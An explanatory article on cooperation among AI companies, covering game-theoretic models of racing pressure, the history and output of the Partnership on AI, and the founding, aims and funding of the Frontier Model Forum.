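# AI industry coordination bodies, from the Partnership on AI to the Frontier Model Forum

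## What problem was cooperation between AI companies meant to solve?

Between 2016 and 2023, artificial intelligence companies set up several organisations to work together on AI's safety and its effects on society, while continuing to compete for customers, researchers and computing power. The two best known are the Partnership on AI, which dates from 2016 and includes charities, campaign groups and academics as well as companies, and the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association that four AI companies started in 2023. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time.

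The argument for cooperation between AI companies starts from a worry about racing pressure, the incentive to spend less time or money on safety because a rival may otherwise get ahead. A company that sells a dangerous product already has reasons to make it safe, since it can otherwise expect to lose customers and end up in court. Competition may weaken those reasons, because a less careful rival may reach the market before a company that spends time and money on safety. Researchers were writing about racing pressure before any of the joint bodies existed.

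### Two companies, careful or rushing

Suppose companies A and B are developing similar AI systems. Each can either rush or be careful, testing its system properly and holding it back if the tests go badly. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a company, taking into account everything it cares about, including the chance of an accident.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
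|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 points by being careful too and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A gets one point more by rushing in either case, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

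The two companies have a collective action problem, even though nobody in this story is reckless. Both gain if both cooperate, but each is tempted not to, or fears that the other will not. Game theorists call this set of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. People still use the label for the AI industry, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

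Trusting B would not give A a reason to be careful here. Even if A were certain that B would be careful, A would still do better by rushing, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

Rushing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4, with the other values unchanged, if customers avoided untested systems or a regulator fined the company that skipped the tests.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
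| **A rushes** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now does better by being careful if B is careful (3 rather than 2), but still does better by rushing if B rushes (1 rather than 0). A's choice therefore depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 3*p* on average, and rushing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. These are equal when *p* is one half, so A gains on average by being careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful.

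If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will be careful, care is worth 1.2 to A and rushing 1.4, so A rushes. At 60%, care is worth 1.8 and rushing 1.6, so A is careful. Only A's belief about B differs between the two cases, not the technology or the market. This is why people who wanted AI companies to cooperate talked so much about trust and the information that would justify it. Cooperation can also fail among companies that all want it, because if each thinks the other will probably rush, both will rush and confirm the other's expectation.

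Game theorists call a game of this kind a stag hunt. It is hard to say which of the two games AI companies are playing, and the answer may depend on the decision they face. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models into strategic dilemmas, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's conduct in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose each round between safe development (one step forward) and unsafe development (one and a half steps and more money immediately, but a growing chance of a setback at the end). They expected players to choose more safely as the maximum risk rose, but found no difference between a maximum of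 60% and one of 90%. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict the choices either. Among the 338 players, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result held up only in some versions of the analysis. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and company boards may behave differently from participants in an experiment. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from racing pressure.

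### Early warnings and promises

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They concluded that the danger generally grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. To the authors' surprise, it also generally grows with how much the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

That is consistent with the 50% calculation because the two concern different information. A company can use knowledge of how close a rival is to judge how much it could gain from a shortcut, and knowledge of how careful the rival is to judge whether it needs one. The teams in the 2013 model also choose their level of safety only once, so none of them can catch a rival cheating and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that watch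 each other and adjust their speed continuously, under a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits. In their model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

Their model also has a middle range of risk in which racing and restraint are both stable, much as in the stag hunt. Below that range, firms that start level with each other and with the state of safety cannot hold back indefinitely. Above it, racing regardless of what the other firm does is no longer stable. In the interior of the range, both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can secure it by slowing down alone because the result depends on how the other responds. If AI companies are in that range, a place where they can establish what to expect from each other could be very useful.

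Calls for such cooperation came well before the modelling was this refined. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 from a conference on beneficial AI, include one against racing, which calls on teams building AI to "actively cooperate" to avoid skimping on safety. Another asks for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. Conn (2017), writing for the institute in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, gave the familiar reason for the race principle, which is that whoever reaches a breakthrough first gets the money, prestige and market power. The list has more than 5,700 signatures, but it does not specify how the teams should cooperate or what should happen to one that cuts corners.

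In 2018 OpenAI made a far more specific promise in its Charter, the company's statement of principles. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stretch of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

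If rivals had believed OpenAI's clause about ceasing to compete with a safety-conscious leader, it would have directly reduced the payoff for rushing, because that leader would have had one less competitor to outrun. But OpenAI reserved the right to decide who counted as safety-conscious, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the features of the company's structure meant to keep its incentives aligned with a good outcome. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published new principles that omit the clause. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) instead says that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Working with a rival for a period is a weaker commitment than ceasing to compete with it,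 and Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

### The case that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made

The fullest argument for cooperation is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI, one of the competing companies, as their affiliation. They define responsible development as keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, based on evidence most people would accept. A responsible company tests its systems, studies their likely effects on society, and is willing to delay or abandon any that don't meet this standard.

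In most industries, they argue, customers, courts and regulators give companies enough reason to make their products safe, but all three are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot tell how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay less for a dangerous one. Developers and regulators cannot measure safety well either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. For example, biased software for assessing defendants before trial harms the accused rather than the court that bought it. A large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter harm beyond that point. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and companies can move to another country. If progress comes in sudden leaps, remedies that work after the fact may come too late.

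Competition makes this worse. Suppose coming first is worth more than coming second, and one company cuts its safety budget to speed up. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Once they have all done so, the companies are in about the same order as before, but with riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they have not cut safety in this way. Askell and colleagues argue that this is because regulation, liability and the market enforce a minimum level of safety in that industry, whereas AI companies in 2019 faced little such pressure.

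The paper distinguishes this from competition in general. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but the public is better off if they fail to solve it, and competition law exists partly to make sure they fail. A race that lowers safety is more like pollution, because people outside the industry bear much of the harm. The paper therefore defines cooperation narrowly, as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Companies that do this can still compete as hard as they like over research and products.

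How much of this holds depends on whether coming first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. Companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think this often outweighs the head start. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage, and they leave open whether AI development will become a collective action problem at all. By 2026 many people at the companies were talking as though it had. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who saw a race that they could not safely slow on their own. This is only testimony, and it is convenient for a company to believe that it would slow down if the others did. But the belief still matters, because the payoff tables depend on what companies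 believe.

The paper centres on five factors that make cooperation more likely. They come from rewriting the tables above with letters in place of numbers. A company should cooperate when *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* is greater than *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *a* is the payoff from mutual care, *b* from being careful alone, *c* from rushing alone and *d* from everybody rushing. The five factors are the probability *p* and these four payoffs. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for a wider public, illustrates most of them with examples from other industries. The last column below applies each factor to the stag hunt numbers, where the break-even point was 50%.

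| Factor | What it means | Illustration | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company thinks it likelier that the others will be careful | Companies disclose what they spend on safety | *p* rises; the break-even point stays at 50% |
| Shared upside | Mutual care is worth more | Fraud and compliance staff from different firms swap methods at events | Raise 3 to 4: break-even falls to 33% |
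| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | Electronics makers had to drop lead solder to sell in the EU, so a rival that kept it was no threat there | Raise 0 to 0.5: break-even falls to 33% |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains less | A maker of non-standard USB plugs gains little, because they fit almost nothing | Cut 2 to 1: break-even falls to 33% |
| Shared downside | Everybody rushing is worse for everybody | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators created and paid for their own inspectorate | Cut 1 to 0.5: break-even falls to 33% |

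These factors reinforce one another. A company that has less to lose from being careful is more likely to be careful, and its rivals can see this, so they trust it more. When one company visibly loses trust in another, the same process reduces both trust and caution.

Askell and colleagues note in their footnotes that trust can encourage cheating when a general rush would be disastrous, which is an awkward exception for a technology that might cause a catastrophe. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, rushing alone has a payoff of 4. If the payoff when everybody rushes is −1, each company would rather be careful alone (0) than join the rush, but would still most like to be the only one rushing. A should then be careful only if it thinks B is *less* than 50% likely to be careful. The solution in this case has to be reducing the gain from rushing alone.

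What should companies actually do? The authors offer four strategies, and say that detailed prescriptions would be premature.

- Spread accurate beliefs about the risks and about how far companies' interests really conflict. Companies should make it common knowledge that they share a concern, across languages and countries too, and avoid hostile talk about races that could make itself true.
- Work together on research problems that everybody has. The suggestions include formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research and defences against the misuse of synthetic media.
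- Open up more of the development process. A company can publish how it makes decisions, explain why it released or withheld a model, let outsiders visit the lab, or pay people to find flaws. The authors suggest doing this by degrees, so that no company risks much at any one step.
- Reward high standards and penalise low ones, through praise and criticism, money, law, or something peculiar to the field such as early access to the newest computing hardware.

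Most of this cooperation works by changing what companies believe about one another. Joint research could also make it easier to develop AI carefully, and openness makes cheating easier to detect, but only real rewards and penalties do much to reduce what a company gains by rushing while others are careful. Governments and customers, not the companies, control several of those rewards and penalties.

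Askell and colleagues also list ways in which their model is too simple. Real companies vary in how careful they are, and they may neglect safety without ever deciding to. A rival often cannot tell whether a company is keeping its word, because "develop responsibly" is vague. The model also treats the race as a single choice, whereas real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate in kind, which ought to make cooperation easier than the tables suggest. Vague promises seem the most serious of these problems for any joint body, since a company can hardly respond to a breach it cannot recognise.

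### Six levels of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers anything from a signature on an open letter to a binding halt. Six levels are worth keeping apart, in rising order of what they ask of a company:

1. **Talking.** AI developers put their names to a common statement, such as the Asilomar principles.
2. **Joint research.** Two companies build a dataset for safety research and let everybody use it.
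3. **Sharing information on dangers.** A company that finds a way around its own model's safeguards warns rivals whose models may have the same weakness.
4. **Common standards.** Every company runs the same tests for dangerous capabilities before it releases a model.
5. **Checking and penalties.** The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants, and a government regulator can impose sanctions.
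6. **Agreed limits on pace.** Rivals agree that none of them will train a stronger model until safety research has caught up. OpenAI's promise to stop competing was a one-sided relative of this.

The strategies that Askell and colleagues propose range from talking to penalties. They don't include agreed limits on pace, which fits their view that careful companies can still compete fully on research. Any agreement between rivals also has to comply with competition law, and an agreement to slow product development could easily violate it. The strategies short of penalties can raise *p*, which may be enough in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by rushing even if it trusts its rivals completely, so a joint body has to impose penalties, or get somebody else to impose them, to change what its members do.

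## What was the Partnership on AI set up to do, and what did it produce?

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. Google took part with DeepMind, the London AI lab it had bought two years earlier. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016), research scientists at the companies had been talking for about a year and had begun discussing a joint non-profit earlier in 2016. The first co-chairs were Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) lists the other leaders as Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Greg Corrado of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi of IBM.

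The companies that founded the Partnership on AI said in their announcement that it would help the public understand AI and "formulate best practices" for the field. It would publish research under an open licence on subjects including fairness, privacy and the reliability of the technology. They added that it did not intend to lobby governments.

One motive was public anxiety about AI. Horvitz complained of an "echo chamber of anxiety", Statt reported in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, and the possibility of regulation was also in the background. In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, Parloff (2016) also thought the founders partly wanted to calm the public, and noted that the five companies were increasingly using AI to compete with one another.

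Horvitz acknowledged that competition in Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, saying that a company with slightly better algorithms gets a lot more attention, which pushes the industry to work "harder and better and faster". Research into the social effects had not kept up, which was part of the reason for the Partnership. Horvitz came close to describing racing pressure, but the founders' remedy was more research and more public discussion. They proposed no agreement among themselves about how carefully or how fast to develop AI.

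Some people did hope that the Partnership would bring rivals closer together. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote of breaking down barriers between AI teams at different companies. The Partnership also asked others in the field for their reactions. Conn reported that Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model of an AI race, replied that it was encouraging to see the industry create a forum for sharing good practice. When reporters asked whether the companies meant to govern themselves, though, the founders replied that the Partnership was not a regulator. Suleyman said the members wanted to learn from one another what was working and what was not.

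### Seven areas of work

The founders divided the work into seven "thematic pillars", which Data & Society, a research institute, listed when it joined in 2017. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's first executive director, explained most of them to a subcommittee of the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018).

- **Safety-critical AI:** systems for fields such as healthcare and transport, where a mistake can kill somebody.
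- **Fair, transparent and accountable AI:** biases in data and design, and ways for a system to explain its conclusions.
- **Collaborations between people and AI systems:** for example, software that helps doctors to make a diagnosis.
- **AI, labour and the economy:** lost and changed jobs, and who gets the gains.
- **Social and societal influences of AI:** effects on privacy, democracy and human rights, including manipulation.
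- **AI and social good:** uses in education, housing, public health and similar fields.
- **Special initiatives:** room for other projects.

The first pillar's name is a little misleading for readers familiar with the argument about racing. Lyons was talking about making sure that tools that replace human judgement in hospitals and cars are trustworthy. Her long list of subjects for best practice did include the safety and "containment" of AI technology, but none of the pillars covered how competition might affect a developer's caution.

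### Members, board and money

The organisation started with only companies as members, but the founders had promised from the start to give half the board to outsiders. They filled those seats in January 2017, when Apple also joined. Ravipati (2017), in *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*, named the six outside directors: professors Subbarao Kambhampati and Deirdre Mulligan; Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts; Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation; Jason Furman, who had been President Obama's chief economic adviser; and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, but it would soon compete with the companies that the outside directors were meant to balance.

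The bylaws, outlined in the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and Google and DeepMind take turns in a single seat. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what a particular study concludes, so that a company cannot use its seat to block an unwelcome finding. The organisation later opened the company seats to businesses other than the founders and planned for a board of 18, as described in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. In March 2026 it appointed Jatin Aythora of the BBC to succeed a chair from Apple.

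Even with equal seats, a small charity has less capacity than Google. Lyons acknowledged in 2018 that campaign groups faced particular difficulties because taking part was often unpaid work, and said the Partnership was developing a programme to support them.

The Partnership on AI's membership grew quickly. In May 2017 it announced 22 new members. Eight were companies, including Intel and Sony, and 14 were non-profits, including Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2019 it had more than 80 members.

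The Partnership is a US charity, a 501(c)(3) organisation. Every member company contributes annually, and the main corporate contributions fund general running costs rather than particular projects, so a company cannot commission a convenient result. According to the Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), companies supplied 53% of that year's revenue and philanthropy the other 47%. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, gave it another $500,000 in May 2026 (Partnership on AI, 2026). The organisation would still have trouble paying its staff if the companies as a group withdrew their funding.

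The Partnership on AI places few binding obligations on its members. Its *Tenets* lists eight principles that members say they "endeavor to uphold." Most are broad, such as seeking to benefit as many people as possible. The sixth is more demanding because it includes opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights, but Statt noted in 2016 that it was unclear how the coalition would hold a member to this. The published rules don't provide for inspections or fines. A member that dislikes a recommendation can ignore it, or leave, as the digital-rights group Access Now later did.

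### Advice for courts and a record of failures

One of the Partnership's first big projects dealt with software that courts use to help decide who should stay in jail before trial. A California bill that would have required such tools prompted the work. The Partnership published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* in April 2019, with text or suggestions from 30 to 40 member organisations.

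The contributors found problems with the tools' accuracy and bias, with how judges and clerks understand the scores, and with accountability. A tool might predict arrests well in one county and badly in another. They drew up ten requirements for jurisdictions to meet before using the tools any further, and advised against detaining anybody based on a score alone. They addressed most of their requests to courts and legislatures, but also asked the companies that make the tools to open their data and algorithms to independent review. In *Partnership on AI*, Xiang, speaking for the Partnership, told VentureBeat that no available tool met the minimum requirements.

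The members agreed on the requirements but not on whether a better tool would ever be acceptable, which is perhaps why people with quite different views could welcome the requirements. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind a pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment, endorsed the principles within days in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It also defended validated risk tools and said it already published its own formula. The endorsement is weak evidence of influence, because Arnold Ventures did not promise to change anything. On the six-level scale, the report was an attempt at common standards, but for courts and their suppliers rather than AI labs.

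The AI Incident Database came closer to the third level, sharing information on dangers. Sean McGregor, who represented the XPRIZE Foundation in the Partnership, began work on it in late 2018. The Partnership launched it two years later with more than 1,000 reports (Partnership on AI, *When AI Systems Fail*). McGregor modelled it on aviation's accident records and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (McGregor, 2020, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). In Incident 72, for example, a social network translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and the user was arrested. A company planning a translation feature can find the case in seconds and decide to label its output as machine translation.

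The database collects articles that journalists and academics have already published, so it does not depend on companies disclosing their own failures. Staff at member organisations supplied much of the early data. According to the AI Incident Database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, this helps explain why Google, Facebook, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft were all among the companies with the most entries. Membership did not keep a company's failures off the list. But a developer that finds a new weakness in its own unreleased model has no duty to report it to the database, and rivals could use that sort of information most.

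McGregor left the incidents without titles, partly because companies and charities would have struggled to agree on any. He had seen one of the Partnership's working groups fail to agree on whether to endorse a dataset and competition that Google launched in 2018, which were meant to reduce bias in image recognition. Members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving the recognition of people at all. McGregor thought such debates were both the Partnership's great weakness and its greatest asset, since they forced opponents to hear each other out.

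A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) reports successes, including an OECD framework for reporting incidents that builds partly on this work. He had also hoped that companies would contribute their own records, but they have contributed far fewer than he wanted. He attributes this to the risk of legal liability. An opposing lawyer would ask for a frank internal account of how a product hurt somebody, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction.

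This complicates the case for cooperation. In the payoff tables, a company holds back because it doubts its rivals, but if McGregor is right, two companies that trusted each other completely would still be reluctant to write down what went wrong.

### Advice for AI developers

Several other projects did produce guidance on how AI developers should behave. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations on when and how to release research if other people could misuse the results or cause an accident with them. The Partnership drew on biosecurity and cybersecurity, where researchers have long handled dangerous information.

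These recommendations are more relevant to racing between labs than most of the Partnership's work, since a lab that pauses to consider misuse may see a competitor publish first. There is little evidence that labs adopted them. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership on AI's ten-year timeline, records that Meta cited them in 2022 when it released the large language model OPT-175B. The citation shows that Meta knew of the recommendations, but it is hard to know whether they changed the release.

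ABOUT ML was a longer project on documentation, the written records of how a developer built an AI system and what it is for. The Partnership published a reference document in 2021, then tested the approach with the UN's humanitarian office, the financial software company Intuit, and Biologit. A White House document on AI rights cited the project. Three pilots are a reasonable test of whether a method is workable, but none of these organisations was competing to build the most capable AI. ABOUT ML and the publication norms are both common standards only in a weak sense, because the Partnership wrote them and left each developer to decide whether to use them.

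In 2021, the Partnership also made recommendations on the treatment of workers who label and check data for AI systems. According to the Partnership's timeline, DeepMind adopted them the next year. Adoption by a leading lab is a better sign of influence than a citation. But these recommendations concern fair treatment of workers, and a lab could follow all of them while cutting its safety tests short.

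The framework on synthetic media (pictures, sound and video made or altered with AI) attracted more direct competitors. The Partnership launched it in 2023 with ten supporters, and it covers the companies that build the tools and the people who create and share the results. Supporters then wrote case studies on how they had applied it. The first 16 to do so included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, and Google contributed one in the final round. The Partnership later drew lessons from 18 supporters' case studies.

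Labelling AI-generated pictures also poses a small collective action problem. A company that labels them may annoy some of its users, and would mind less if its competitors did the same, so a standard that several companies support at once could help. The framework also goes a step further than a bare recommendation, because it has case studies that outsiders can read. It still falls short of the fifth level, checking and penalties, because each organisation supplied the account of its own conduct.

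Also in 2023, the Partnership published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other people build products, and the most capable of them are called frontier models. The Partnership describes the guidance as a framework for companies that provide foundation models, adaptable as the models become more capable. Of all the Partnership's outputs, the guidance applies most directly to the companies in the race. If every provider ran the same tests before release, none would fall behind its rivals by testing. But the guidance is voluntary, and the Partnership cannot make a provider follow it when a rival is about to launch.

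The Partnership returned to the subject in its 2025 progress report, which examines how providers document the effects of their models after release and describes the difficulties they have. The report covers only this practice, so it cannot be used to judge how far a given company follows the guidance as a whole.

The second level, joint research, accounts for rather little of the output. In December 2019 the Partnership on AI introduced SafeLife, a set of safety tests for reinforcement learning, the method of training an AI system through trial and reward. It also worked with the BBC and the human rights group WITNESS on a challenge to detect deepfakes. Much of its other activity has been discussion in working groups and at annual meetings. This is a good use of a forum, but its effects are hard to trace. The organisation believes that conversations among its members inspired a later industry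 coalition on labelling the origin of media.

### The tenth year

By July 2026 the Partnership on AI had more than 150 members in over 20 countries, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). The member list in its latest annual report includes Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI, as well as the ACLU, UNICEF and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and xAI, which are among the main competitors at the frontier, are not on the list.

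The organisation works more closely with governments than it once did, although it still does not regard itself as a lobbyist. It held its first policy forum in 2023 and helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It now works on human connection, jobs, AI safety, business use of AI and public policy. The safety work includes advice on when to monitor AI agents for failures in real time. Its plan for 2027 to 2031 focuses on trust, with particular attention to well-being and shared prosperity.

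Two new projects, the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report, are meant to find out whether any of this works. Organisations will use the hub to record what they are doing and what came of it, and the report will assess the results. The hub opens to the public in spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, the chief executive, said in the Partnership on AI's announcement that the field has plenty of principles but lacks "proof". Her criticism is fair, and it applies to much of the Partnership's own first decade. The hub could provide a modest check on companies if the assessors can verify what companies choose to enter, but nothing announced so far would penalise a company for a bad result.

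### How much of this was about rivalry?

The Partnership on AI's stated aims barely address competition between developers. Its four official goals are to share good practice, inform the public, provide a place for discussion and encourage beneficial uses. Its eighth tenet, which expresses a wish for cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers, comes closest to the argument for cooperation that Askell and colleagues later made. The Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from about 2021, answers a question about AI's biggest risks by naming safety, fairness, transparency and effects on society, but not competition between developers.

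The regular meetings may have helped anyway. Researchers from Google and Microsoft who sit in the same working group get to know each other, which could make each company more confident that the other will be careful. But these groups also include charities and universities, and their members talk mostly about other things. The founders had also promised to publish the details of their discussions, which is good for public trust but makes the Partnership an awkward place to tell a competitor about an unfixed weakness.

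The Partnership had a reasonable argument for its breadth. Lyons told Congress that a gulf between the people building AI and the people living with it would cause harm and slow progress. She thought the problems were too varied for any one organisation or discipline to solve, and wanted people with different interests to shape the industry's practices. Most of the harms visible in 2018 were also of this kind. Courts were already using biased software, whereas a race to build dangerous general-purpose AI was still largely a forecast.

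That argument is strong for the subjects the Partnership chose. A group of AI companies alone would probably have written a worse report on pretrial detention, and might not have written one at all. The argument is less persuasive as an answer to racing pressure, where labs don't know what their rivals are doing and face no penalty for cutting corners. A civil liberties lawyer on the board cannot assure a company that rival labs are finishing their tests, though the lawyer can tell it a great deal about the people its products affect.

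## Why did four AI companies found the Frontier Model Forum in 2023?

By 2023 the predicted race to build powerful general-purpose AI was under way. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March, and its competitors rushed to release their own chatbots. Also in March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

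The letter was part of a change in what people wanted governments to control. The Partnership on AI's report on pretrial detention covered one use of AI. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and if it can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger comes from the model itself. Only a few companies could train the most capable models, so governments began to negotiate with those companies directly.

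### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" that day, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

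The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' promises. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to guard unreleased models against theft, and to report publicly on new models' abilities and limits. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any yet released, so they did not apply to GPT-4 and its rivals. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

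In the second commitment, the companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" where they could develop and adopt shared safety standards and tell one another about new capabilities, emerging risks and attempts to get around safeguards. On the six-level scale, this covers sharing information on dangers and common standards, but not penalties or limits on pace.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July, five days later. They must have been planning it already, but the wording of the announcement suggests that they drew on the White House commitments. One of the Forum's four aims was to support uses of AI against climate change, cancer and cyber threats, which is an odd aim for a safety body. The eighth commitment gives the same three examples in almost the same words.

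### Why not use the Partnership on AI?

The White House commitments explain the Forum's timing better than the need for it, because the companies could have kept their promise by joining an existing organisation. Google and Microsoft had helped found the Partnership on AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had once been on its board. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight more companies that made the commitments that September, and none of them has joined the Forum.

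The founders did not explicitly say why they started a new body when the Partnership on AI already existed. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they praised the Partnership's contributions and promised to look for ways to work with it. Anna Makanju of OpenAI came closest to explaining the decision. She said it was vital that AI companies, "especially those working on the most powerful models", find common ground on safety, and called the Forum "well-positioned to act quickly".

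The four companies may have wanted to move faster, since a few companies with similar products can agree more quickly than a hundred organisations, including broadcasters and civil liberties groups, on how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Secrecy is probably a better explanation, because the Partnership's founders had promised to publish the details of their discussions, while the Forum's founders wanted "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about risks. Such sharing would be similar to responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

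The Forum's subject matter does not fully explain why the companies founded it, because the Partnership on AI was also working on safety guidance for general-purpose models in 2023. The Partnership published that guidance a few months after the Forum's launch.

A less flattering explanation is that the companies wanted to deal with governments as a group, without non-profits holding half the board seats. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as a trade organisation that would try to craft new rules for AI, and possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". These motives are compatible, since a company can want both a private place to discuss dangerous capabilities and a say when officials consult the industry about rules.

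### How the four companies designed it

The founders wanted to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments, academics and campaign groups, and support useful applications, such as those addressing climate change and cancer. The Frontier Model Forum has since dropped the last aim and now has three mandates, covering best practices and standards, the science of safety, and information sharing. The 2023 announcement referred to "a wide range of potential risks", but the Forum now concentrates on severe threats to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Bias and privacy, which the seventh White House commitment covers, are largely outside its work.

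The Forum is legally a trade association, a non-profit that companies in one industry fund and govern. US tax law classifies such bodies under section 501(c)(6), whereas the Partnership is a charity. A 501(c)(6) organisation may lobby without limit, but the Forum states that it does not lobby.

The Frontier Model Forum's promise not to lobby still allows it to give the companies a joint voice in policy. Its *Publications* includes five formal responses to US government consultations between September 2024 and March 2026, one of them on the Trump administration's AI action plan, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. US disclosure law generally does not count such public comments or testimony to Congress as lobbying, so the Forum is not breaking its promise. Each company also employs its own lobbyists.

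Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure averages about half a million dollars for each of six members, a tiny sum for companies of this size.

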